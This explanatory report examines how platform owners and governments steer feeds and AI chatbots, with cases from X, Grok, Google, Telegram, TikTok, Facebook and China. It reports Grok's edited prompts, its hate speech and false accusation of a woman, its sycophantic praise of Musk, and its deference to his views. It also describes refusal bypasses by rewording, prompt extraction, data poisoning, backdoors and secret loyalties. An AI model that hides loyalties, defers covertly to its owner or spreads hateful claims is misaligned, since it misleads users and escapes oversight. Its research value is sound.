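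An owner can credibly deny manipulating the feed partly because the feed was never neutral. A study described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed wrongly counts outrage as interest. An owner accused of boosting the angrier party can point to that tendency, whether it is the real cause or an excuse.

### What holds an owner back

An owner usually needs employees to make the change, and any of them can refuse, keep a copy of the instruction or talk to a journalist. Narayanan pieced together Facebook's 2018 ranking formula partly from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. But only a few people may need to know. Twitter kept its ranking weights separate from the rest of its code because engineers adjusted them often, and changing a number draws less attention than adding a program.

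Narayanan doubts that engineers have much control over what their systems do. Facebook changed its formula in 2018 to favour posts from friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead. This is a good reason to doubt that an owner could plan the course of a public debate, but a weaker reason to doubt that an owner could get particular accounts more views. Facebook was trying to improve the quality of people's interactions, which is hard to measure, whereas an owner who boosts twenty named politicians can check their view counts the same day and adjust the boost.

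Users and advertisers can leave a platform. A platform is more useful to each person when more people use it, so losing some users can lead others to leave. The same effect also discourages leaving, because anyone who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays. Advertisers can leave more easily, since they can spend their money elsewhere. Their departure would hurt a company that depends on advertising more than one backed by a state or by an owner rich enough to cover the losses.

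The law can impose costs too. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation (Chan, 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). The fine was for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, involving the paid checkmark, the public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). None of the breaches concerned what the ranking system favoured.

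### When an outsider uses the owner's tools

A careless owner can give outsiders some of these advantages. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets, so an operator could buy a boost by subscribing. The subscription's web page advertised priority for replies but, as Narayanan noted, did not mention the boost for ordinary tweets.

X's current system also lifts some posts from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, to give newcomers a chance. A network of small, new accounts would qualify, although the rule lifts only one post per feed. Chatain argues that the features that help a platform grow also attract manipulators.

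Carelessness or an accidental tilt becomes owner steering once the owner knows who benefits and leaves things alone for that reason. Suppose a platform's security team finds 3,000 fake accounts praising the minister who is about to rule on the company's merger, and an executive tells the team to deal with other cases first. Nobody changes any code or boosts a post, but the decision to wait is deliberate, hidden and made for the company's benefit.

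When an owner leaves an outside operator's network running despite a warning from the security team, both sides benefit, even if they never speak to each other. The operator keeps its accounts, and the owner gets the network's praise for a minister without having produced it. If investigators later expose the network, the company can present itself as a victim. To show otherwise, investigators would need the internal record of who saw the warning and what that person decided.

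## What changes when the owner also controls the AI assistant?

A platform owner can shape a feed only by using posts that somebody has already written, but an owner who also runs an AI assistant can change what the assistant writes. X is the best-documented case. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which develops the chatbot Grok. X users can question Grok privately or tag it under a post to get a public reply. A person who asks Grok about a minister gets one answer, with no competing posts beside it to compare.

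### Where a company can steer a chatbot

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples and ratings that teach it which answers count as good and which requests to refuse. Both steps change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can find a political instruction by reading those numbers. The company can also give the model written instructions, called a system prompt, and rewrite them in minutes. When a chatbot searches the web, the company also chooses and configures the search tool. A filter, usually a separate program, can block the question or the answer.

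| Point of control | What the company can change | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts the model learns from | Nothing directly |
| Fine-tuning | Which answers earn a good rating | Nothing directly, though a pattern may emerge over many answers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The text, if the company publishes it or the chatbot repeats it |
| Search | Which sites the chatbot finds and trusts | The sources it cites, but not the ones it passed over |
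| Filters | Which questions and answers to block | A refusal or a missing reply, usually without the reason |

### The Grok record

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user asked the model who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all its instructions, eWeek reported. One was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said had not asked anyone first. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

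Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control outside the prompt. A change in Grok's search results might also explain the difference.

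Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim about the killing of white farmers that Musk had repeatedly promoted. It did so when users asked about a baseball player's salary, a picture of a dog and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the replies, and CNBC reproduced them. They were easy to notice because the questions had nothing to do with South Africa. An instruction that affected only answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

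xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt that had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it did not disclose what happened to those responsible. Nor did it explain how an unauthorised person had such access, as heise noted in *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

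Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI itself changed Grok's published prompt, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) and to assume that some information from the media was biased (Fortune, 2025). Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". By 8 July, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*).

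xAI's explanation was that an update late on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours, until the company paused the bot (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025)). Its engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the posts to three lines, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. So when a thread contained hate speech, Grok joined in. xAI removed the old code and published a new prompt. The explanation is plausible, but it makes an accident of posts that came days after xAI had deliberately told Grok to be less cautious.

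That same week, the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one of Grok 4's answers on Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views (MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025)). The programmer Simon Willison got a similar result on his first attempt. He asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported, and its visible reasoning log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel". When he asked whom "one" should support, it consulted a range of sources and drew up a table of arguments.

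Willison found no instruction in the prompt to look up Musk. He guessed that the model had information about who owned its maker and used the owner's opinions when asked for its own, probably without anyone intending it. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line telling Grok to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It had already said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model (The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025)).

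In November 2025, Grok posted that Musk was the greatest person in modern history and would make a better film star than Tom Cruise. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the chatbot, and many of the posts disappeared. Some of the questions looked quite straightforward, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, and Musk did not explain what was adversarial about them.

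### Who ordered the changes

The public has only xAI's account of the February and May edits. The company has not named either employee, and nothing published shows whether Musk ordered the edits.

The evidence about the summer of 2025 is much better, because xAI made those changes officially and Musk often announced them. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation in a reply to a user, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's next answer was low fertility rates, one of his own causes (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems through the system prompt, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). This is close to a first-hand statement that the owner was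 working on the instructions himself.

The New York Times tested the effect of the instructions by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Under May's prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under July's, it answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents. Without xAI's editorial instructions, Grok's answers were close to neutral, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Varying the prompt this way is a good test of its effect, though 41 questions is a small set.

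By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025)). xAI therefore did steer the answers, but rather clumsily. An update just after the antisemitic posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed it within days (heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*).

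The July changes meet the tests of authority and direction, so they count as owner steering. They were partly in the open, because Musk had promised fixes on X and xAI had put its prompts on GitHub, although few users would look there. Users had heard that Grok was politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". The February line is closer to a covert influence operation, but xAI denies that anyone in charge was responsible for it, as it does for one other edit.

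### Skew without an order

A chatbot's political slant doesn't prove that anyone deliberately put it there. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published a test in which it asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026)).

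OpenAI replied that the researchers had used the API and asked a question that forced a choice, whereas ChatGPT aims to be objective by default. The consumer apps did refuse the question. But Parikh found that simple rewording got past the refusals and produced mostly the same picks, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. Only 8 percent of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, so few voters would have seen either model's picks this way.

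Grok's picks seem to have come largely from its web searches. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). With web access, its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. The model writes its own search queries, so the slant could come from the queries, the search tool or how the model weighs what it finds. The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, so deliberate steering is possible.

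Models can also pick up a slant from the text they learn from and from the people who rate their answers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a paper on secret tampering with AI models, explain that developers train on trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and can rarely trace a bias to particular examples. Further training can suppress the obvious bias while subtle patterns persist, and people disagree about what neutral would be. Musk presumably did not choose Grok's politics, since it often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes, and he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

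It is harder to argue that bias is unintentional when a model avoids or distorts subjects that a government restricts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated about four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. A US agency has an interest in that result, and some of the difference could come from training on Chinese web text, which already reflects censorship. But companies also choose their training texts. If a company drops a set of newspapers because of their politics, the resulting skew is deliberate, though users can't distinguish it from an accidental one.

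### Ranking posts with a Grok-based model

Musk announced in October 2025 that X would delete all the hand-written rules in its ranking system within four to six weeks, and that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video", more than 100 million a day (Social Media Today). By January 2026 he was saying that AI alone had driven the feed since November.

The code that X published in May 2026 uses Grok's technology for two jobs. The part that predicts likes and replies borrows its design from Grok-1, an earlier model that xAI had released openly, but it learns from what each user has liked, answered and shared. It isn't a chatbot, and nobody can steer it with written instructions. A second part, called Grox, sorts new posts by topic and flags spam and breaches of X's rules. Grox uses a Grok model that handles both text and images, according to an unofficial guide by dicemanorama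 (2026), and models of that kind do take written instructions.

If the owner who wants a new airport has no language model, the engineers told to demote posts against it must collect thousands of examples, hire people to label them, train a classifier, connect it to the ranking score and do it again for each language. Many people would know, and each step would leave files behind. But if a language model already rates every post for quality and the ranking system demotes posts with low ratings, the owner can add one sentence to the model's instructions: "Treat exaggerated claims about noise or pollution as low quality." The model can apply it in any major language, even to posts that never use the word "airport", and the ranking code doesn't change. The sentence would also catch some complaints about motorways and nightclubs, which would make it easier to defend as a general rule.

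Such an instruction would be less exact than a multiplier, as xAI's trouble with Grok's prompt suggests. There is no evidence that X has used one for this purpose, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code back from the finished feed and found that it used Grok for moderation, ranking and the notes that the system attaches to posts. The release did not include Grok's prompts or weights. The European Commission has opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's deployment in the EU.

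X has also planned to let users give instructions. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) describes a prototype with a text box at the top of the feed and the example "More funny content, less politics". If the company also had instructions about politics, users would still see only their own.

### Secret loyalties

Users caught the Grok edits because they could print the edited line or screenshot an odd reply. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe steering that would be much harder to catch, in which an AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users or the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. They mainly worry about people who might use AI to seize power. They also warn that a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later models it helps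 build.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish secret loyalties from two cruder forms of tampering, ideological bias and backdoors. An ideological bias appears across many answers, so testers can find it by asking enough political questions. A backdoor can survive testing because it stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, activates it. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would work out for itself when to act for its master and when to behave normally. The same training method could produce a backdoor in a weak model and a secret loyalty in a strong one. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty but might soon gain them.

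An outsider can try to plant such behaviour by putting poisoned text on the web for developers to collect. In one experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. But the outsider can't be sure the text will get through the developer's data filters. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne count a company's own executives among the possible insiders, since they can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Their definition of integrity excludes "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change would still violate it even if the owner had authorised it.

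If an owner adds a self-serving instruction to the chatbot's system prompt, a user may be able to get the chatbot to repeat it, an employee who reads it can object, and the company can delete it in a minute. If the owner instead has the model trained to be loyal to them, there is no written instruction to find. Asking the model about the loyalty would be useless if it had learned to hide it, and removing the loyalty would take retraining by people who knew it was there.

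Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions lie somewhere between the two. The prompt contained no instruction to run them, and the behaviour favoured the owner, but xAI said nobody had put it there. Users discovered it because xAI let them read the model's reasoning log, which a company that wanted to hide such behaviour could withhold.

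## What have owners done in their own interest?

Users could read and screenshot Grok's edited instructions. Changes to a feed or a search page rarely leave such clear evidence, and the evidence for them falls into four grades. An intervention is admitted if the company acknowledged it or carried it out openly, documented if internal messages or files show it, reported if employees described it to journalists, and inferred if outsiders worked it out from what the platform displayed.

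The claim that a company made a change should be graded separately from any claim about its motive. A company can admit that it pushed a news story down but deny that it meant to help a candidate, and the admission does not show what its motive was.

### Campaigns in the open

In April 2023 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies was preparing to vote on Bill 2630, widely known as the fake news bill. According to Brito and Frontini (2023), in *Brazil Supreme Court justice orders investigation into Google, Telegram execs*, the bill would have required search engines and messaging services to find and report illegal material, a task that had fallen to the courts, and fined them heavily if they failed. Google and Telegram both used their own services to oppose the bill.

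Google told users on its Brazilian home page that the bill could "increase confusion about what is true or false in Brazil". The page also linked to a text criticising the bill, as Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, reported. In a filing to the Supreme Court, Google Brasil acknowledged the messages and argued that the home page is not advertising space. It said it often uses the page to give its opinion or support a cause, and mentioned vaccination campaigns and the deaths of Pelé and Queen Elizabeth II.

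Telegram went further on 9 May and sent a message to all its Brazilian users. According to The Brazilian Report (2023), the message warned of an attack on Brazilian democracy and claimed that the bill would "kill the modern internet". Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered Telegram to delete the message and publish one he had dictated, and Telegram complied.

Both companies admitted what they did, and anyone who saw the messages could tell who was behind them. This was owner steering by the tests of authority and direction, but it was not an influence operation because it was not hidden.

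Other parts of Google's campaign were harder to see. NetLab, an internet research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, studied them in a paper that Moraes quoted at length in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Inquérito 4.781 Distrito Federal* (2023). From late April, Google spent about $135,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements against the bill. NetLab found that these advertisements did not appear in searches of Meta's public advertisement archive for terms related to the bill. To find them, a researcher had to know to look at Google's own page in the archive.

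In its most serious allegation, NetLab wrote that the data "suggest" Google was using its search results to turn users against the bill. Between 23 and 28 April, NetLab's researchers searched for the bill anonymously, through a VPN, to imitate a Brazilian user with no search history. Google's own blog post against the bill came up among the main results, next to news sites and the official pages of Congress.

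Google Brasil denied ever favouring particular content in search, arguing that the results are automatic and that users cannot change their order, by paying or in any other way. But the allegation was that Google had changed the order itself. NetLab's test cannot show that it did, because Google was a central party in a national controversy and a post giving its position might have ranked high without any help. To show a tilt, the researchers would have needed a comparison, such as the ranking of similar posts by companies that did not own the search engine. The evidence for the home-page message is therefore stronger, since it is an admission, whereas the tilt in the results is an inference with a plausible innocent explanation.

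NetLab also reported that a search on 29 April returned an advertisement from Google itself that called the proposal the "Censorship Bill". Google says it never used the term.

Moraes accepted in his order that platforms may lobby like any other interest group if their methods are lawful and morally acceptable. On 2 May, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a preliminary enquiry into whether Google and Meta had abused a dominant position (CADE 2023). The national consumer agency told Google to carry arguments for the bill as well, according to the news site Cleber Toledo. On 12 May, Moraes ordered a police investigation of executives at Google and Telegram.

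The Federal Police concluded that the campaign amounted to abuse of economic power and manipulation of information, according to a television report summarised in NetLab's *Federal Police investigates abuse of economic power and manipulation of information* (2024). The police believed the companies had tried to get users to coerce members of Congress. Telegram replied that it had published a lawful opinion piece. But prosecutors found too little evidence of a crime, and Moraes closed the case in June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed investigation into Google and Telegram representatives over alleged misinformation*. He allowed the evidence to go to civil or administrative proceedings.

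The police findings are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the acts the companies had already acknowledged. The bill never reached a vote. Its sponsor in the Chamber, Orlando Silva, asked for a postponement because he feared defeat, and the bill then stalled in a working group. Nobody has measured how much Google and Telegram contributed to this outcome.

TikTok ran a similar campaign in the United States in March 2024, when a House committee was considering a bill to make its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sell the app or lose access to American app stores. CBS News' *TikTok told users to contact their representatives* reports that users saw an alert reading "Take action: Speak up against a TikTok shutdown". The alert opened a page that asked for a ZIP code and offered a link to call the user's representative. TikTok warned of a "total ban" that would "destroy the livelihoods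 of countless creators", according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024).

Semafor (2024) reported that some congressional offices took as many as 50 calls and that the committee then approved the bill unanimously. The campaign may even have hurt TikTok. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said the flood of calls from children was exactly why the bill was necessary.

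The bill's sponsors called TikTok's phrase "total ban" a lie because ByteDance could sell the app (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign*, 2024). TikTok answered that the bill had "a predetermined outcome: a total ban" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). TikTok's claim was a prediction about whether ByteDance could or would sell, and each side had reasons to state its own prediction as fact.

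A less noticed problem was the choice of recipients. The sponsors said that TikTok had sent the message to "an unknown number of users", and Krishnamoorthi said that most of the alerts went to minors. Only TikTok could check how many users received the message or how many of them were minors. Every recipient knew that the message came from TikTok, but, as in Zittrain's voting scenario, nobody outside the company knew who had not received it.

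### Changes inside the feed

In September 2021 the New York Times reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved a plan, code-named Project Amplify, to show Facebook users favourable stories about Facebook in their feeds. The idea came from an internal meeting in January, according to the NZ Herald's republished version of the report. One person with knowledge of the meeting told the Times that the idea "shocked" several executives there, according to Fox Business' *Facebook using news feed to showcase positive stories about itself*. MediaPost's *Facebook Now Using News Feed As Part Of Aggressive Image-Reshaping Push* adds that Facebook tested the plan in three American cities, using a system called Quick Promotes to place the posts.

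The evidence comes from current and former employees who spoke to reporters. The posts carried a Facebook logo, so users could tell who had put them there, much as with Google's home-page message. Users would not have known that the posts belonged to a project for improving the company's image, but few people would expect a company's posts about itself to have any other purpose. The logo made this labeled steering by the owner rather than a covert campaign to change what users think of the company.

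Twitter did not label the changes it made in February 2023. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events, traces them to the Super Bowl, when Joe Biden's tweet about the game got nearly 29 million views and Musk's got a little over 9.1 million. At 2:36 on Monday morning, Musk's cousin James wrote to Twitter's engineers asking for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on it. Musk's deputies had told the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem.

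By Monday afternoon, Twitter engineers had written code that let Musk's tweets skip the filters that choose what people see. It also multiplied his tweets' ranking scores by 1,000, which left other posts almost no chance of outranking them, and lifted the limits that stop one account from flooding the feed. Engineers called it a "power user multiplier", though it applied only to Musk. Users who opened the app that day found a dozen or more of his posts and replies. Twitter later lowered the factor, but the boost was still in place when Platformer reported on it on Tuesday.

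Musk called the article "bogus" that Friday and blamed a disgruntled employee, whom he threatened with legal action. He wrote that a review of his likes and views over six months disproved the claim that Twitter had boosted his tweets "above normal levels". He mentioned a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* that the article's two writers stood by it.

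The denial is compatible with most of what Platformer described. A six-month review could easily miss a change that lasted a few days at full strength. The phrase "above normal levels" also depends on what Musk considered normal. Some engineers estimated that the system had been showing his tweets only about half as often as it should have, so he may have believed that the boost merely corrected a fault. Fixing any such fault for everybody would have been an ordinary repair, but the engineers wrote an exception for the owner. The bug could explain the replies that filled people's feeds, but not the multiplier that documents and several employees describe. Earlier that week Musk had also asked users to wait while Twitter made "adjustments to the uh .… 'algorithm'", which suggests that there was something to adjust.

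The boost is the clearest example of an owner steering a feed, because the owner demanded it, it favoured him, and nobody told users about it beforehand. It is less clear that it was an influence operation. Platformer's sources describe him as worried about his popularity rather than trying to change minds on a particular subject. But the multiplier applied to everything he posted, so it amplified his political opinions as much as his other posts.

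TikTok's practice of "heating" videos was more routine. In January 2023 Forbes reported that employees could push a chosen video into people's feeds until it reached a set number of views. According to Search Engine Journal, Forbes drew on an internal guide called the MINT Heating Playbook and interviews with six current and former employees of TikTok and ByteDance. TikTok confirmed the practice and said it used heating to introduce celebrities and new creators to its users.

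Forbes's sources gave a more commercial reason for heating. According to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*, they said staff used it to win over influencers and brands, who saw high view counts but did not know where they came from. If so, heating misled the people whose videos TikTok promoted as much as the people who watched them. Google and Meta did similar things but disclosed them.

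The playbook put heated videos at 1 to 2 percent of all daily views. TikTok told eMarketer (*TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven*, 2023) that they made up about 0.002 percent of videos in its For You feeds, and that only a few employees in the United States could approve them for American users. Both percentages can be right, because one counts views and the other counts videos. Together, they would mean that a heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. That ratio is rough, since the figures may cover different dates and countries, but it may explain why TikTok gave the share of videos rather than the share of views.

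None of these accounts shows that TikTok heated videos for political reasons. The US Justice Department still cited heating in a 2024 court filing as a sign that covert manipulation by China was more than a theoretical risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion* (2024). Heating proves that employees had a manual tool that could be used for such manipulation, but it would take other evidence to show that a government ever used it.

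### The New York Post story

Conservatives' best-known complaint about platform owners concerns a moderation decision by Twitter. On 14 and 15 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published three articles based on emails from a laptop that reportedly belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter stopped its users from sharing links to the articles, and anyone who had already shared one could not tweet again until they deleted the link. Twitter still let people discuss the articles' contents.

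Three complaints to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, alleged that this was an illegal corporate gift to Biden's campaign. Twitter replied that it had followed its existing rules on hacked material and on private information such as email addresses and phone numbers. Yoel Roth, the head of its site integrity team, declared that federal agencies had warned of a possible leak of hacked documents before the election, and that he had heard rumours it would involve Hunter Biden. The commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) concluded that Twitter had "credibly explained" a commercial motive, and the commission dismissed the complaints.

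The vote was unanimous, and two Republican commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, went further in a separate opinion. In *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, they warned that with billions of posts to choose from, "even well-meaning observers may see political intent where there is none". They also noted that under election law even a product with an openly partisan bias can be a commercial one. A commercial motive therefore means only that Twitter did not make a campaign contribution, and does not establish whether the people who made the decision also preferred Biden. The commission decided on the complaints and Twitter's replies alone, without investigating.

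Facebook sent the story to outside fact-checkers and showed it to fewer people during their review, but did not block it. A company spokesman announced this on Twitter the same day, and Zuckerberg confirmed it in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024. He wrote that the FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian operation concerning the Biden family, and that Meta no longer demotes stories while it waits for fact-checkers, according to Fortune (2024).

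Internal messages also provide evidence of what Facebook executives were thinking. A House subcommittee published messages from the day of the first article in October 2024. Some employees thought the story was exactly the kind of leak the FBI had told them to expect. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, wrote to a colleague that the company's decisions "could colour the way an incoming Biden administration views us", as quoted in the New York Post's *Facebook execs suppressed Hunter Biden laptop scandal to curry favor* (2024).

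The newspaper concluded that Facebook had limited the story to please Biden. The message shows that a senior executive had the company's political interests in mind that day, and no one has shown as much about Twitter. But it does not show that those interests decided the matter, since the FBI's warning gave Facebook a separate reason to act. Republicans drafted the subcommittee's report and chose what to quote, so the full exchange could make the message look better or worse. The newspaper was also writing about the treatment of its own story.

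### The same standard for both sides

The direction test applies to moderation as well as ranking, so a moderation decision that helped one side proves little without evidence of purpose. The most useful evidence is an instruction that names the beneficiary or a rule that staff applied to only one side.

The Musk boost has both, but Twitter's treatment of the New York Post story has neither, as far as anyone has shown. Twitter's rule on hacked material dated from March 2019, well before the story. Complainants pointed out that Twitter had not blocked a New York Times story about Donald Trump's taxes, but that story discussed his tax returns without reproducing them. In October 2020, the month the Post story ran, Twitter narrowed the rule to block only material that the hackers or their associates posted themselves. Twitter had probably decided that the rule worked badly, though a company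 that had stretched its rule and been caught would do the same.

Complaints from the left and the right can both fail because outsiders see a result that suits the owner's supposed preferences, but nobody produces a decision that caused it. In 2018 some prominent Republicans' accounts disappeared from the suggestions in Twitter's search box. The company blamed a technical error that was not limited to one party, and the accounts were back within a day of press reports about it. NetLab's complaint about Google's search results, which came from the left in another country, had the same weakness.

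Readers should judge evidence by the same standard whichever side it helps. Platformer's report relies partly on unnamed employees, so a reader who accepts it cannot dismiss Clegg's message, a written record with a name on it, because Republicans published it. Readers who treat that message as proof that Facebook acted for Biden would also have to accept a good deal of weaker evidence against Musk.

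### How the cases came out

| Case | Evidence for the change | Evidence for the motive | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's home-page message, 2023 | Admitted | Admitted: to influence debate on the bill | Anyone could see it |
| Google's search results on the bill, 2023 | Inferred; Google denies it | None | University study |
| Telegram's message, 2023 | Admitted | Admitted: to oppose the bill | Every Brazilian user got it |
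| TikTok's notification, 2024 | Admitted | Admitted: to stop the bill | Recipients and congressional offices |
| Project Amplify, 2021 | Reported | Reported: to improve Facebook's image | Employees talked to the press |
| Boost to Musk's tweets, 2023 | Documented and reported; Musk denies it | Reported: to restore his reach | Crowded feeds, then employees and documents |
| TikTok's heating, 2023 | Documented, then admitted | Reported: to attract influencers and brands | Employees and a leaked guide |
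| Twitter's block on the New York Post, 2020 | Admitted | Disputed; no internal evidence of a political motive | Users could not share the link |
| Facebook's demotion of the same story, 2020 | Admitted | Disputed; one message shows political concern | Company statement, then Congress |

Users noticed the open campaigns and the blocked link immediately. The three changes to feeds became public because employees talked, and in two cases employees also handed over documents. The allegation about Google's search results, the weakest in the table, is the only one that came from outside measurement. Clegg's message came out after four years, because the party that felt wronged by Facebook had gained control of a House committee.

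The known cases are therefore probably not typical. The Musk boost involved about 80 people, some of them angry, and was crude enough that users noticed it before they read about it. A smaller change, such as a boost of 1.2 to a few accounts made by two trusted engineers, would have had far fewer potential witnesses and no visible effect.

Employees who talk also run a risk. Mollman reports that Musk threatened in December 2022 to sue staff who leaked confidential information, and Platformer reports that he dismissed an engineer who told him that people were losing interest in his tweets. A company can make another such leak less likely without changing how it ranks posts.

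## What happens when a government directs or presses the owner?

In those cases, companies changed what people saw for their own reasons, but a government can also bring about such changes. A state that can order them by law and punish refusal is in effect the platform's owner. Officials can also press for changes informally, while the company keeps the legal right to refuse, or the company can choose to cooperate.

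### Command: China and Russia

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. According to the translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), companies must promote content that fits "mainstream" values in the places users see first, such as front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities. The same rules require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid them to rig trending lists or search results. Companies are therefore barred from steering users for their own purposes but required to do so for the state. Although the rules are public, users cannot tell which trending items were promoted because of them.

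A month later, the authorities told provincial offices to enforce the rules. The aims included carrying forward "Core Socialist Values" and safeguarding national security, according to DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022).

Lu and Pan, in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, found that accounts affiliated with the state produced a large share of the trending videos on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. They and two colleagues then collected more than five million videos from over 18,000 such accounts for *Decentralized Propaganda in the Era of Digital Media* (2025). They describe how tens of thousands of government workers and insiders make videos, and how material moves up from local offices as well as down from Beijing. When central and local accounts posted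 matching videos, the local account posted first in 55 percent of cases, according to *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Local videos dealt more with everyday good conduct than with ideology, and they drew more likes, shares and comments.

State videos may therefore trend because people like them, because Douyin must promote suitable content, or both. Researchers cannot separate these causes by counting videos; they would need ByteDance's records of how it ranked each one.

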